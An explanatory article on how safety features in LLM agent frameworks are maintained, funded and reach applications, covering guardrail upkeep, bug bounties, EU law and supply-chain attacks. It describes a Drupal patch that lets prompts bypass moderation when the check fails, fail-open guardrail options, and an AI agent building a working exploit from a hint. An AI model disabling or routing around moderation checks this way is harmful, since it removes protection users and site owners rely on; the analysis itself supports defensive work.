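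Developers get some warning before a feature disappears. LangChain's policy for its JavaScript packages is to avoid deprecating a feature until a better alternative exists, and to keep a deprecated feature working through the current minor version and the next. Minor releases are at least two or three months apart, so a developer could have less than half a year to migrate. That should be enough for a team that reads release notes, but many small applications have nobody who reads them.

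langchain-classic gives users of the old chain more time, although its support was always limited to security fixes and ends this month. A change in OpenAI's library would not normally count as a security flaw, even if it disabled a safety feature. If OpenAI makes another change like the one in 2023, LangChain's maintainers will therefore probably leave the chain broken. By then most developers should be using something else, but those who aren't will be people who haven't touched their application in years.

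### Drupal's check and a fix that lets text through

Drupal, an open-source framework for building websites, had a similar problem with OpenAI's moderation service. Its code was written to handle a response with a list of results, and it raised an error when the response had a different structure.

A user called dudeweb reported the problem and posted a patch that checks whether the response contains a usable result. If it doesn't, the patch logs a warning and lets the prompt continue to the model unchecked. A comment in the code calls this a "hard safety check", but the next comment is more accurate: "Log and silently allow (fail-open, NOT fail-hard)".

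Dudeweb reported that the patch seemed to work, and the error had gone. But on any site where OpenAI's responses kept arriving in the unexpected form, the patch would have switched moderation off entirely, and the only sign would have been a warning in a log that site owners may rarely open.

Another user, nodles, got rid of the same error by updating the library that connects PHP, the language Drupal uses, to OpenAI. This was a much better fix because it addressed the likely cause and left the check in place. But the error was stopping every prompt, including harmless ones, so it's understandable that somebody with a broken website would try the patch first.

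A framework's maintainers, who know its code, can spare their users this choice by handling the provider's changes themselves. In version 2.0.0-M5, the Java framework Spring AI replaced its connection to OpenAI with OpenAI's official Java library. The change affects moderation and all the framework's other OpenAI features. In the documentation, the maintainers promise no breaking changes for people who use the existing settings, and ask them to report any problems.

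### Guardrails that outsiders maintain

An integration with an outside guardrail has at least two owners, since one group runs the guardrail and another runs the framework. If either group changes its interface, somebody has to update the code that connects the two.

Pebblo, a data-safety tool with several LangChain integrations, needed frequent updates. LangChain merged at least six changes to its Pebblo code between roughly April and June 2024. Some added features, such as a record of which versions of the Pebblo client and server an application was using. Others kept up with changes to Pebblo's own interface. A change from 3 June, listed in LangChain's *Commit Graph*, updates the data sent to Pebblo's "discover" service and reformats the field names. Its description gives "N/A" for both documentation and unit tests.

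A server built for one spelling of a field name may ignore or reject another. LangChain's maintainers could not have known about the new names unless somebody from outside told them.

Two contributors, Rahul Tripathi and Dristy Srivastava, account for at least five of the six changes. They evidently know the product, which helps while they are available. If they moved on, a LangChain maintainer would have to learn Pebblo's interface before fixing anything.

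The tool for ZenGuard, another outside guardrail, was missing from the files that make LangChain's components available for import, and its documentation needed correcting. LangChain fixed both in version 0.2.6 of langchain-community. The guardrail's code already existed, but before the fix, a developer importing components the usual way might not have found it.

The Pebblo and ZenGuard integrations were in langchain-community, which LangChain is now winding down. Their owners can publish separate packages, as UiPath does, but must then test against each new version of LangChain themselves. Users have to notice that the integration has moved, since an application can keep running the old copy until something breaks.

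A detector can also become less useful while its code still works. In April 2024 the contributor asofter upgraded the model that langchain_experimental used to detect prompt injection. Detectors need such upgrades even if nobody reports a bug, because attackers change their wording and newer models may recognise attempts that older ones miss. LangChain has since archived langchain_experimental, so nobody can upgrade the detector there any more. An application that still uses it will keep getting results, with no error to show that they are getting worse.

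### How much work goes into upkeep

Liu and colleagues collected 42,267 commits from eight of these frameworks and used a small language model to sort them by purpose, based on their messages. It found that 40.8% improved features, 27.4% corrected defects and 24.3% adapted the code to changing requirements. The remaining 7.5% mixed these purposes, as mattflo's change did when it repaired the moderation chain and added asynchronous use.

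The shares varied between projects:

| Framework | Improved features | Corrected defects | Adapted to change | Resolved issues in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 43.4% | 23.7% | 25.2% | 709 |
| CrewAI | 44.2% | 24.5% | 24.0% | 89 |
| Haystack | 42.6% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 1,405 |
| LangChain | 39.2% | 26.9% | 25.3% | 511 |
| Letta | 38.1% | 33.5% | 23.2% | 135 |
| LlamaIndex | 34.2% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 770 |
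| Semantic Kernel | 51.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1,108 |
| SuperAGI | 46.0% | 32.8% | 17.2% | 4 |

About half of all commits corrected defects or adapted the code to change, so upkeep is a large part of the work even in young projects. Liu and colleagues suggest that Semantic Kernel's low share of corrections reflects a mature, stable codebase. That may be right, but the share would also be low if maintainers left more defects unfixed.

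SuperAGI is a toolkit for autonomous agents. Its developers added nearly three million lines of code in 2023 but did very little afterwards, so any safety features in that code have presumably had little maintenance since.

In the same study, the median time maintainers took to resolve an issue ranged from under a day to about two weeks, depending on the framework, and a minority of issues took much longer. The moderation chain's repair was slow by that standard. Its first issue was more than three months old before anyone proposed the change that fixed it.

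These medians almost certainly understate how long maintainers take to resolve issues, because all 4,731 issues in the study are closed and linked to a pull request. They indicate how long a repair tends to take when somebody makes one, but not how long an ignored request waits.

The sample is also uneven. Haystack and Semantic Kernel supply more than half of the issues, while a median for SuperAGI would be based on only four issues. Before filtering, the sample had only 558 closed issues from LangChain, which looks low for a project whose issues and pull requests, numbered together, had passed 36,000 by April 2026.

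The figures also do not separate safety features from everything else. Bugs made up 22% of the issues, infrastructure 14% and coordination between agents 10%, but a broken moderation filter would simply count as a bug. A researcher could get closer to a separate figure for safety features by listing the guardrails in each framework and tracing every later change to their files. Running each guardrail's published example against the latest libraries would also reveal failures that nobody has reported yet.

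## What maintainers gain and lose by adding safety features

About half of the commits to these frameworks fix defects or adapt the code to change, and every new safety feature adds to that work. Whether maintainers add a feature depends partly on which company pays them and what it sells. Companies rarely explain these decisions publicly, but their price lists, security bulletins and rules for vulnerability reports give a fair idea of what a feature is worth to them.

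### What start-ups give away and what they sell

LangChain and CrewAI both give their frameworks away and charge for platforms on which companies run and monitor agents. LangChain's *Pricing* lists the plans for its platform, LangSmith: a free plan for one person, a plan at $39 per user a month, and an enterprise plan with a negotiated price. LangChain also charges for usage. CrewAI's *Plans for every stage* lists an enterprise plan and a free plan with 50 workflow runs a month.

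| Feature | LangChain | CrewAI's platform |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Free, as middleware in the framework | Free plan |
| Human approval or input | Free, as middleware in the framework | Free plan |
| Tracing (a record of each run) | 5,000 runs a month free, then charged | Free plan |
| Redaction of personal data | Free as middleware; also part of a hosted gateway | Enterprise only |
| Sandbox for model-written code | $8 of use included, then charged by the second | Not listed |
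| Sign-in through a company's own system, and detailed access roles | Enterprise only | Enterprise only |

A LangChain hosted sandbox with one processor and 2 GiB of memory costs about 9 cents an hour plus storage, so the included $8 covers more than 80 hours. Automated monitoring costs far more. LangSmith Engine, which searches the records of an agent's runs for failures and suggests repairs, costs roughly $7 to $45 each time it runs. It runs every six hours, so the daily cost is roughly $28 to $180. A hobbyist can add a guardrail for free, but the free plan doesn't include Engine, so they have to look for the guardrail's failures by hand.

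Both companies openly seek business customers. CrewAI offers enterprises "the governance to keep it in production". When LangChain moved the components with CVEs out of its main package in 2023, it listed "production ready" among its aims for what remained. LangChain also publishes its scanning policy, *Vulnerability Management & Scanning Policies*, which points customers to security certificates and audit reports they can use in their own supplier checks.

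It is harder to show that either company keeps a safety feature out of its free framework in order to sell it. LangChain archived its free sandbox in January 2026 and now charges for a hosted one, which may suggest that motive. But running other people's code on a server costs money, and LangChain also recommends sandboxes from other companies and still offers its redaction middleware for free.

LiteLLM's gateway is a clearer case of charging for protection. The only guardrail LiteLLM lists as enterprise-only is a check that removes passwords and access keys from requests. Companies can run the gateway on their own servers, so the charge probably isn't for computing. LiteLLM more likely charges because large companies worry most about leaked keys and have the budget to prevent leaks.

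### Why IBM publishes so many bulletins

IBM issues security bulletins for Langflow in the same format it uses for its commercial software, and files them under its data platform business. On 21 August 2026 it told users to upgrade to version 1.11.2, and a week later to version 1.11.3. Neither bulletin offered a workaround, so a careful operator had to install both releases.

IBM doesn't explain in the bulletins why it does this for free software. Presumably it wants to sell products and services built around Langflow to companies whose security departments expect such notices. Microsoft still patches AutoGen, a project it no longer invests in, perhaps for a similar reason, since a large company that abandons one project can lose customers for its other projects.

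IBM also limits what it promises. Its bulletin on the hard-coded password, *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026), provides the severity score "as is" and makes customers responsible for assessing the impact on their own systems. This disclaimer is standard, and it is reasonable because IBM can't know whether a customer's server is open to the internet.

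Publishing bulletins also makes Langflow look worse than a project whose maintainers find and fix the same flaws without telling anyone.

### Model providers and guardrail vendors

OpenAI's usage policies give it a documented reason to want moderation in other people's applications, and its free classifier makes those policies easier to follow. The classifier probably also makes OpenAI's models easier to sell, though OpenAI doesn't give that as a reason for offering it. LiteLLM's list also includes guardrails from Amazon and Google, which sell access to models through their cloud services.

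A guardrail vendor has a simpler motive, because the guardrail is its product. The vendor needs a framework for a connection to its users and, ideally, for knowledge of how attackers work. In July 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Huntr, the bug bounty site that LangChain used at the time. Huntr's *Huntr 2.0 FAQ* states that the two companies will work together to strengthen the defences in Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' guardrail. Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 and now runs contests in which researchers attack AI agents for prizes.

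Huntr cited relief for maintainers, who no longer have to sort through its reports, as a major reason for the change. But maintainers also lost a source of valid reports. If Huntr hadn't processed a report by 31 July, it kept the report private and paid nothing for it, so some maintainers may never hear about a real flaw unless the researcher resubmits it elsewhere.

Vendors also have to avoid annoying their customers. At least three of the products on LiteLLM's list (Akto, CollieAi and Noma) can monitor traffic without blocking it. At least four others, including Prisma AIRS, have a "fail-open" option, which lets text through when the check itself fails. These options make commercial sense because a shop will notice within minutes if a guardrail blocks its orders but may never notice an attack that the guardrail missed.

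### What volunteers want

Volunteers get none of this income, and there is little direct evidence about why they add safety features to orchestration frameworks. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers...* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) provides some evidence from open source more generally. It covers maintainers who had fixed at least one valid flaw through Huntr. First, 51 maintainers listed what helped and hindered them. Then 90 rated the answers, and 17 gave interviews.

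Help with creating a CVE came second from last among the features that maintainers found useful when reviewing reports. This is weak evidence against the idea that maintainers fix flaws for the sake of the public record, because the survey covered what helps them review reports, not why they fix flaws, and a maintainer can dislike the paperwork and still want a clean record.

LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2026, accepts reports about langchain-community but offers no bounties for them, because the community maintains the package. This is understandable for a company with a limited budget, but it gives researchers less reason to look for flaws in the work of volunteers, who have the least time to look themselves.

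### The cost of seeming to promise protection

Some drawbacks of adding a safety feature are easy to predict. Langflow's new login default locked out users who had upgraded, AutoGen's container default broke programs that had previously worked, and users complain when a filter blocks harmless messages. Less obviously, once maintainers offer a protection, they become responsible for making it work.

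LangChain's file-search middleware, for example, is supposed to restrict an agent's searches to a folder the developer chooses. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langchain-Anthropic package*, the middleware checked the starting folder but not the search pattern or the real location of the files it found, so a search could reach files elsewhere on the machine. Kennedy's draft threat model had described part of this problem in April 2026. LangChain had to publish an advisory because the middleware didn't enforce the folder limit it offered. The same access would probably have counted as expected behaviour if LangChain had offered an unrestricted file search with a warning.

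The safety features that Langflow's maintainers added have also had security flaws. Signed-in users could bypass its code scanning and restrictions on custom components to run their own code, as IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* explains. Langflow also encrypted stored secrets, but when the operator's own secret had fewer than 32 characters, it generated the encryption key with an ordinary random-number generator, whose output an attacker may be able to predict. That flaw received a CVE as well, according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access*.

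A cautious maintainer could prefer a warning in the documentation to an imperfect protection. The warning would be safer for the maintainer, but users are usually better off with the protection, as long as nobody tells them it is perfect.

Given these trade-offs, maintainers are likely to favour features that have a clear test of success, need little upkeep, and either close a CVE or help win a business customer. Restricted loaders, access roles, run records and hooks all fit this description. Moderation and prompt injection detection fit it badly because they raise false alarms, need regular updates and depend on disputed definitions.

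Several cases in these projects don't follow the pattern:

- Chase added moderation to LangChain in its first months, with no CVE to close and no enterprise plan to sell. The provider's rules were the reason given.
- LangChain ships redaction free in its framework, even though CrewAI's prices suggest that companies would pay for it.
- Microsoft moved AutoGen's code execution into a container, knowing that this would break programs, and explained the change by the risk to new users.
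- Langflow kept automatic login on for years, despite severe CVEs and a parent company with business customers.

Langflow's case is the hardest of these to explain by incentives, because nearly all of them favored changing the default. Its developers evidently cared more about getting newcomers started quickly. Incentives therefore predict fairly well which kinds of features maintainers will build, but predict poorly when they will turn them on.

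### How bug bounties direct attention

A bug bounty pays researchers for valid vulnerability reports, so what counts as valid influences where they look. On Huntr, nine reports about LangChain show a payment, and all nine received a CVE. Seven of them earned $125 each and the other two earned $20 each, for a total of $915. None of the 15 reports marked "informative" shows a payment, although seven are labeled "critical".

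Accepting a report can lead to both a CVE and a payment, so the CVE didn't necessarily cause the payment. But a researcher who read this list would learn to look for a coding error in a document loader rather than spend a week trying to manipulate a model.

LangChain's rules also determine which code researchers examine. In its 2024 bounty rules, LangChain excluded the langchain_experimental package and warned that reports about it would be marked as "interesting or waste of time". The February 2026 policy covered open-source repositories with roughly 50,000 or more downloads a day, but again excluded langchain_experimental, as non-production code. A few months later, the package had about 84,000 downloads a day by Ecosyste.ms's count, well above the threshold, and it contained some of LangChain's most dangerous components.

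Rewards are higher than they were under Huntr. By early December 2026, LangChain had paid $13,250 through its Intigriti programme, at an average of $631, which implies about 21 payments. Yet the programme describes itself as "without bounties" and leaves rewards to LangChain's discretion, so the payments may have been discretionary or may date from before a change in the rules.

Paying people to find flaws doesn't ensure that maintainers fix them. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected 6,427 Huntr reports about AI projects and other open-source software. Among flaws with a severity rating, maintainers of AI projects had left 49.5% unfixed after publication, compared with 0.3% for other projects. Huntr also offered to pay maintainers for fixes, so the lack of any reward can't fully explain why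 so many flaws in AI projects went unfixed.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The reports about other software date mostly from 2021 to 2023 and those about AI projects from late 2023 to early 2025, so maintainers of AI projects had less time to act on them. The results are also preliminary. Still, only a very large correction would close the gap.

Public counts are incomplete too. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the CVEs in their AI sample were missing from the US National Vulnerability Database, which many alert systems use. A maintainer who cares about the public record may therefore feel less pressure from an unlisted flaw than from a listed one that is no worse.

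### Do content-safety requests get less attention?

They do get less attention in the channels that companies set up for vulnerability reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products, LangChain among them. 96 had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 48 mentioned problems specific to AI. The researchers counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each kind of problem:

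| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the direction is clear and contrary to what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues matched 320 publicly reported AI incidents to companies in the study, and most of the incidents concerned content safety.

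The companies gave fair, practical reasons for keeping such reports out of a system designed for bugs that can be fixed. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excluded problems that researchers can't reproduce consistently, and OpenAI pointed out that some problems can't be fixed directly. The reports may still be handled elsewhere. Google, for example, has a separate reward programme for abuse of its AI products.

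Framework maintainers seldom have a second channel of that kind. LangChain's Intigriti rules exclude harmful model output on the grounds that frameworks "are not designed to protect against" it. LangChain has a better excuse for this exclusion than a model provider would, because it can't retrain a model. But anyone who wants to report that an agent insulted a customer has to file an ordinary issue and hope a maintainer takes it up.

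Much less is known about what happens to those ordinary issues. There seems to be no study comparing how quickly framework maintainers respond to content-safety requests and to other requests. More than three months passed before anyone proposed a repair for LangChain's broken moderation chain, but the project also let a bot close requests for a sandbox, which had nothing to do with content. Vendors do give content checks plenty of attention, and have filled LiteLLM's list with them.

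### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

For companies that sell in Europe, some of this is no longer a matter of choice. The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Its full text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). How much it demands depends on a person's or company's role:

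| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Anyone who supplies software commercially | Assess risks, meet security requirements, test regularly, handle vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases, report serious problems |
| Open-source steward | A company or foundation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use, without selling it | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with authorities, report serious problems |
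| Exempt | Contributors who don't control releases; individuals who publish free software without making money from it | None |

Manufacturers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, according to the law firm BCLP. The European Commission explains that stewards face no fines. They also can't label the software they support with the CE mark, which signals that a product meets EU rules.

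Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027. The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026 and require a first report within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Manufacturers must notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, of any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident, such as malicious code getting into a product. They don't have to report ordinary bugs or flaws that the maintainers fix before anyone exploits them.

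Legal commentators disagree on whether stewards already have to report. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the September rules as duties for manufacturers, while TechTarget includes stewards. The Commission lists reporting among a steward's duties but gives no date for it, so a cautious steward would report now.

It isn't clear whether LangChain has only a steward's duties for its free framework. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July. Under that guidance, a company that offers free and paid versions of the same software has only a steward's duties for the free version. But free software can still count as commercial if the company uses it to make money from other products or services, though selling support or training separately isn't enough. LangChain's free framework also brings customers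 to LangSmith, so a lawyer could argue either way.

The paid platforms are easier to classify under the law when customers install them. The LangSmith and CrewAI enterprise plans allow this, so both companies probably count as manufacturers of that software. Software that customers can only use over the internet usually falls outside the law.

A company that builds LangChain into a product it sells has to check the components it uses, but doesn't become responsible for LangChain's own compliance. Many companies may not know this. In a Linux Foundation survey, 66% of respondents were unfamiliar with the law, up from 62% in 2025.

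The law concerns cybersecurity, so it gives companies a reason to fix a loader or a login page but little reason to add a filter for insults.

### Who should be responsible?

LangChain's maintainers put much of the responsibility on application developers, mainly arguing that developers know the context in which their application runs. A framework's maintainers don't know whether an agent runs on a student's laptop or a bank's server. The online shop's developers know how large a refund should be, which staff can approve one, and whether customers can write in the delivery notes. LangChain recommends that developers who connect applications to outside resources consult their company's security team, but they can do this only if the company has one.

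The LangSmith SDK advisory about prompts from strangers divides responsibility in a similar way. The maintainers accepted that the SDK should treat strangers' prompts differently. But the SDK can't protect a company whose own accounts have been taken over, and the company is responsible for checking prompts before using them, according to OSV. This division seems fair because only the company can decide who gets an account.

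Some people, including SecDim in its criticism of LangChain's loader, want framework authors to do more. They can point out that many applications inherit each decision a framework author makes. If a thousand developers each have to discover the same dangerous setting, some will miss it. Framework authors also know things their users don't. The shop's developer, for example, had no reason to suspect that streaming an agent's progress would save and reload its messages. LangChain partly accepts this argument in its own rules, which give priority to flaws in a project's default behaviour.

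The two sides disagree much less when they discuss a particular setting. A loader shouldn't expose every secret on the server, whatever the shop does, so that restriction belongs in the framework. Deciding whether an email address in an order record is a leak or a necessity requires knowledge of the shop.

How much a maintainer's legal duties should depend on earning money from the framework is hard to settle. A volunteer who gives code away may stop if doing so brings legal duties, whereas a company that earns money from a framework's popularity can afford to do more. The Cyber Resilience Act roughly follows this reasoning. It ties the heaviest duties to commercial supply and exempts contributors who don't control releases.

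This leaves a gap for an application like the shop's assistant. If it runs on the shop's website and customers install nothing, it probably isn't a product under the Act. If LangChain is only a steward, the authorities can't fine LangChain either. The assistant could fall under the Act if the shop put it in a mobile app, because the Act covers remote services that an app needs to work.

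## How framework choices reach downstream applications

A downstream application is software that depends on a framework, such as an online shop's assistant built on LangChain. When LangChain's maintainers release a new safety feature, it can protect the shop's customers only after the shop installs a version that includes it and has it switched on. The feature then has to inspect the right text or action and recognise what is wrong with it. Some of the protection can be lost at each step.

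### A simple model of reach

A rough way to estimate how much protection arrives is to multiply four shares:

share of harmful cases stopped = u × a × c × d

- u is the share of applications running a version that has the feature.
- a is the share of those applications in which the feature is active.
- c is the share of risky events that the feature inspects.
- d is the share of harmful events that it catches, among those it inspects.

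Suppose 60% of applications run a framework version recent enough to include a safety feature, and the feature inspects half of the risky events and catches 70% of the harmful ones among them. It would stop about 1% of harmful cases if it is opt-in and 5% of those applications turn it on, compared with about 17% if it is opt-out and 80% leave it on. These values are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the factors are independent.

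| Situation | u | a | c | d | Harmful cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1% |
| Opt-in with a perfect detector | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Opt-out | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 16.8% |
| Opt-out, with every application up to date | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 28.0% |
| Opt-out, with every risky event inspected | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 33.6% |

With these values, perfecting an opt-in detector would gain less than half a percentage point, while turning it on by default would gain almost 16 points with no change to the detector. Once the feature is on, coverage matters more. LangChain's email redaction, for example, checks only one of three routes by default.

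A strict default can also discourage developers from upgrading. If half of the up-to-date applications stayed on an older version to avoid it, the opt-out feature would still stop about 8% of harmful cases. But the applications that stayed on the older version would also miss every other fix.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. Suppose one event in 10,000 is harmful, and the feature wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless events it inspects. Out of a million events, the opt-out version would stop about 17 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 2,400 harmless ones. The opt-in version would stop one harmful event and block 150 harmless ones. These false alarms add to the case for leaving content checks off by default.

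The independence assumption is probably wrong sometimes. Developers who turn on an opt-in feature may be the ones whose applications attract the most abuse. If that 5% of applications received 30% of the harmful cases, the feature would stop about 6% of them, not 1%. An opt-out default could also lower d, because someone who never asked for approval prompts may click "approve" without reading them.

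### What agent projects contain

A September 2026 study by Dai and colleagues of 157 open-source agent projects gives some idea of real values, though few of the projects are frameworks. The researchers searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent" and added projects from curated lists. A repeat of the searches in May 2026 returned 5,852 results, including duplicates. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars, connected to a language model, and let it act on something, such as files or a browser. Almost half the final set were coding or software-engineering agents.

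Reviewers then read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent could act, which safeguards limited it, what the tests covered, and how ordinary actions could combine into something harmful. Every record had to cite a specific file. Automated searches and language models helped find and summarise the evidence, and people checked it. The researchers developed their categories as they worked and didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed, so some of the counts could be slightly off.

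Approval's lead over sandboxing and permission rules held in each of these situations:

| Situation the reviewers found | Projects | With approval | With a sandbox | With permission rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several routes to similar powers | 152 | 93% | 70% | 66% |
| The model's choice can affect processes on the host machine | 131 | 94% | 69% | 69% |
| An action checked in one mode is reachable in another | 123 | 93% | 68% | 67% |
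| Untrusted text can influence a later action | 45 | 87% | Not reported | 60% |

The 45 in the last row looks low, since most agents read text from outside. The reviewers counted a risk only where they found evidence of it in the repository, so they probably missed some cases.

A change of mode can reduce c without anyone noticing. A coding agent may ask for approval while a person is typing but not when it runs overnight on a server, even though the project has approval code in both cases. Dai and colleagues recommend tying each control to the thing it protects, such as a password or a folder, so that the control applies however the agent reaches it.

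Only 5.1% of projects had tests for prompt injection and similar attacks, while 60.5% had some kind of security or safety test. Attack tests were even rarer among the projects that needed them. The researchers calculated that 97.8% of those projects had none, which is probably 44 of the 45 in the table's last row. They suggest writing tests that fail when somebody removes a safeguard.

The study can't be used to estimate a or d, because it records only which safeguards are present. It may also understate what frameworks contribute, because the reviewers examined each project's own repository and could have missed behaviour that comes from its dependencies.

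### Why repaired flaws stay open

Developers usually don't have to switch on a security repair. If the repair is complete, a, c and d are all close to 1, so its effect depends almost entirely on how many applications install it.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open-source language models. Among those that listed their dependencies in a configuration file, 75.8% included at least one version with a known vulnerability. The paper counts 30 repositories with such a file, and no whole number out of 30 gives 75.8%, so the exact share is uncertain, though it is a large majority.

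Maintainers who updated a package often did so quickly, with half of the updates coming within 11 days of the release of a safe version. But only nine of the repositories (17.3%) had any merged pull requests about vulnerabilities. The 11-day figure therefore covers only maintainers who made updates, and there is no equivalent figure for repositories where nobody did.

These repositories hold code for models, not applications built on frameworks, and researchers often stop maintaining such code after publishing a paper. A company with a security scanner should update vulnerable packages sooner. A project that lists a vulnerable package also may not use the vulnerable part of it. Still, the study gives little reason to assume that most applications get a fix within weeks.

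Delays also occur before a fix is available. Half of the vulnerabilities in the study's packages went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in Python packages generally. LangChain's loader flaw, CVE-2025-68664, went unnoticed for two and a half years, which is fairly short by comparison.

Attackers have exploited these delays in Langflow. Langflow's developers fixed CVE-2025-3248 in version 1.3.0, in spring 2025. The flaw let anyone who could reach a server run code on it without logging in, through a feature meant for checking users' code. In May 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. CVE-2026-0768 similarly let attackers run Python code without an account. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were exploiting it by 1 September 2026.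 In mid-October, *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) also reported attempts to exploit a critical Langflow flaw.

An older flaw makes the delay easier to measure. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a bug in Langflow's profile pictures that let strangers read files from the server, including the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Langflow fixed the bug in version 1.7.1, released before version 1.9.0 came out on 14 April. Between 19 and 31 August, at least four months after the fix, CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses sending requests that matched the attack. By then Langflow had reached version 1.11.5.

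CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, and its count covers attempts, not successful break-ins. But attackers would have little reason to keep looking for this bug if everybody had upgraded. CrowdSec also tells operators to replace the signing key after they upgrade, because somebody who had already copied it could keep using it.

Six other Langflow flaws were in CISA's catalogue by late August. Langflow is an easier target than most frameworks because it runs as a server that attackers can find by scanning the internet, and automatic login was on by default until October. LangChain is a library inside other people's applications, so an attacker who knows of a flaw in it still has to work out which websites use it and whether they use the vulnerable function.

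### From a public clue to an attack

Operators may now have much less time to upgrade. Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains open-source software in the programming language OCaml, made this argument in August 2026, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) brought it to a wider audience in October. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes repairing cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers:

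1. A private report arrived about a flaw that let visitors read files they shouldn't. Somebody had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable model.
2. Madhavapeddy gave an AI agent the affected code and a rough idea of the problem. It found several related flaws and built a working attack in under a minute.
3. Madhavapeddy opened a public pull request with the fix, so that more people could review it.
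4. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's own website received requests that matched the flaw.

Madhavapeddy argues that keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready no longer delays attackers much, because an agent needs only a hint about where to look. The post cites an older experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their CVE descriptions, and 7% without them. It also reports that attackers took 20 hours to start exploiting CVE-2026-33017, another Langflow flaw.

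The ten minutes could be a coincidence, since automated scanners send this kind of request to websites all day. According to the post, attacks now begin an average of seven days before the patch. That average includes attacks on flaws that attackers discovered themselves, which faster patching can't prevent. But the experiment with the agent is hard to dismiss, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4.

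LangChain publicly merged its November 2025 template fix a day before the advisory came out. An agent that reads every merged change would examine such a fix even if its title were as vague as "serialization patch". Maintainers would therefore be safer releasing the fixed version and the advisory as soon as possible after the code becomes public, even if that means less review.

### When the update is the attack

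Installing updates quickly can also expose applications to malicious releases. On 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft Agent Framework to PyPI, the Python package registry. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, confirms that Microsoft hadn't authorised versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 and that both stole credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

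According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), written for the cloud security company Wiz, the first malicious version appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second 33 minutes later. Both were gone by about 21:30. During that time, a developer could have received the malware just by installing the framework without specifying a version, or by letting an automated tool accept the latest update.

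The packages included a small file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even if an application never loaded Agent Framework. It collected keys from settings and files, requested access tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and then sent everything to a public website for inspecting web requests.

None of the framework's safety features could have helped, because the malware didn't go through an agent. Code review on GitHub couldn't have caught it either, because according to Taylor, the malicious code was in the published packages and never in the repository. Read found no matching release on GitHub and noticed that the first package lacked a file that Microsoft's releases normally include, which suggests the attacker built it separately and uploaded it directly. The cause is still unconfirmed.

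The damage was probably small. Agent Framework gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in the 55 minutes. The website that received the stolen data captured at most 50 requests, and one machine could have sent several. But a single request might have contained a company's cloud keys. Taylor tells anyone who installed either version to replace every credential the machine could reach and rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

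A more popular package can spread malware much further. Earlier in 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway with guardrails from more than 40 vendors. They got its publishing token through a compromised copy of Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the releases.

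PyPI used this to estimate how many people install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, so it would have had around 258,000 in that time. The malicious versions made up 40% to 50% of these. The figures count downloads, many by automated systems, so the number of people affected is much smaller.

Guardrail libraries are targets too. Vulners' *PT-2026-41973* records a malicious release of one called guardrails-ai, which PyPI blocked within about two hours.

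### How long to wait before updating

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version younger than, for example, three days. The timings from these cases show both why this helps and what it costs:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Malicious Agent Framework releases available | About 55 minutes |
| Malicious guardrails-ai release available | About 2 hours |
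| Malicious LiteLLM releases available | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Langflow's CVE-2026-33017, from advisory to first known attack | 20 hours |
| PyPI's example of a cooldown | 72 hours |

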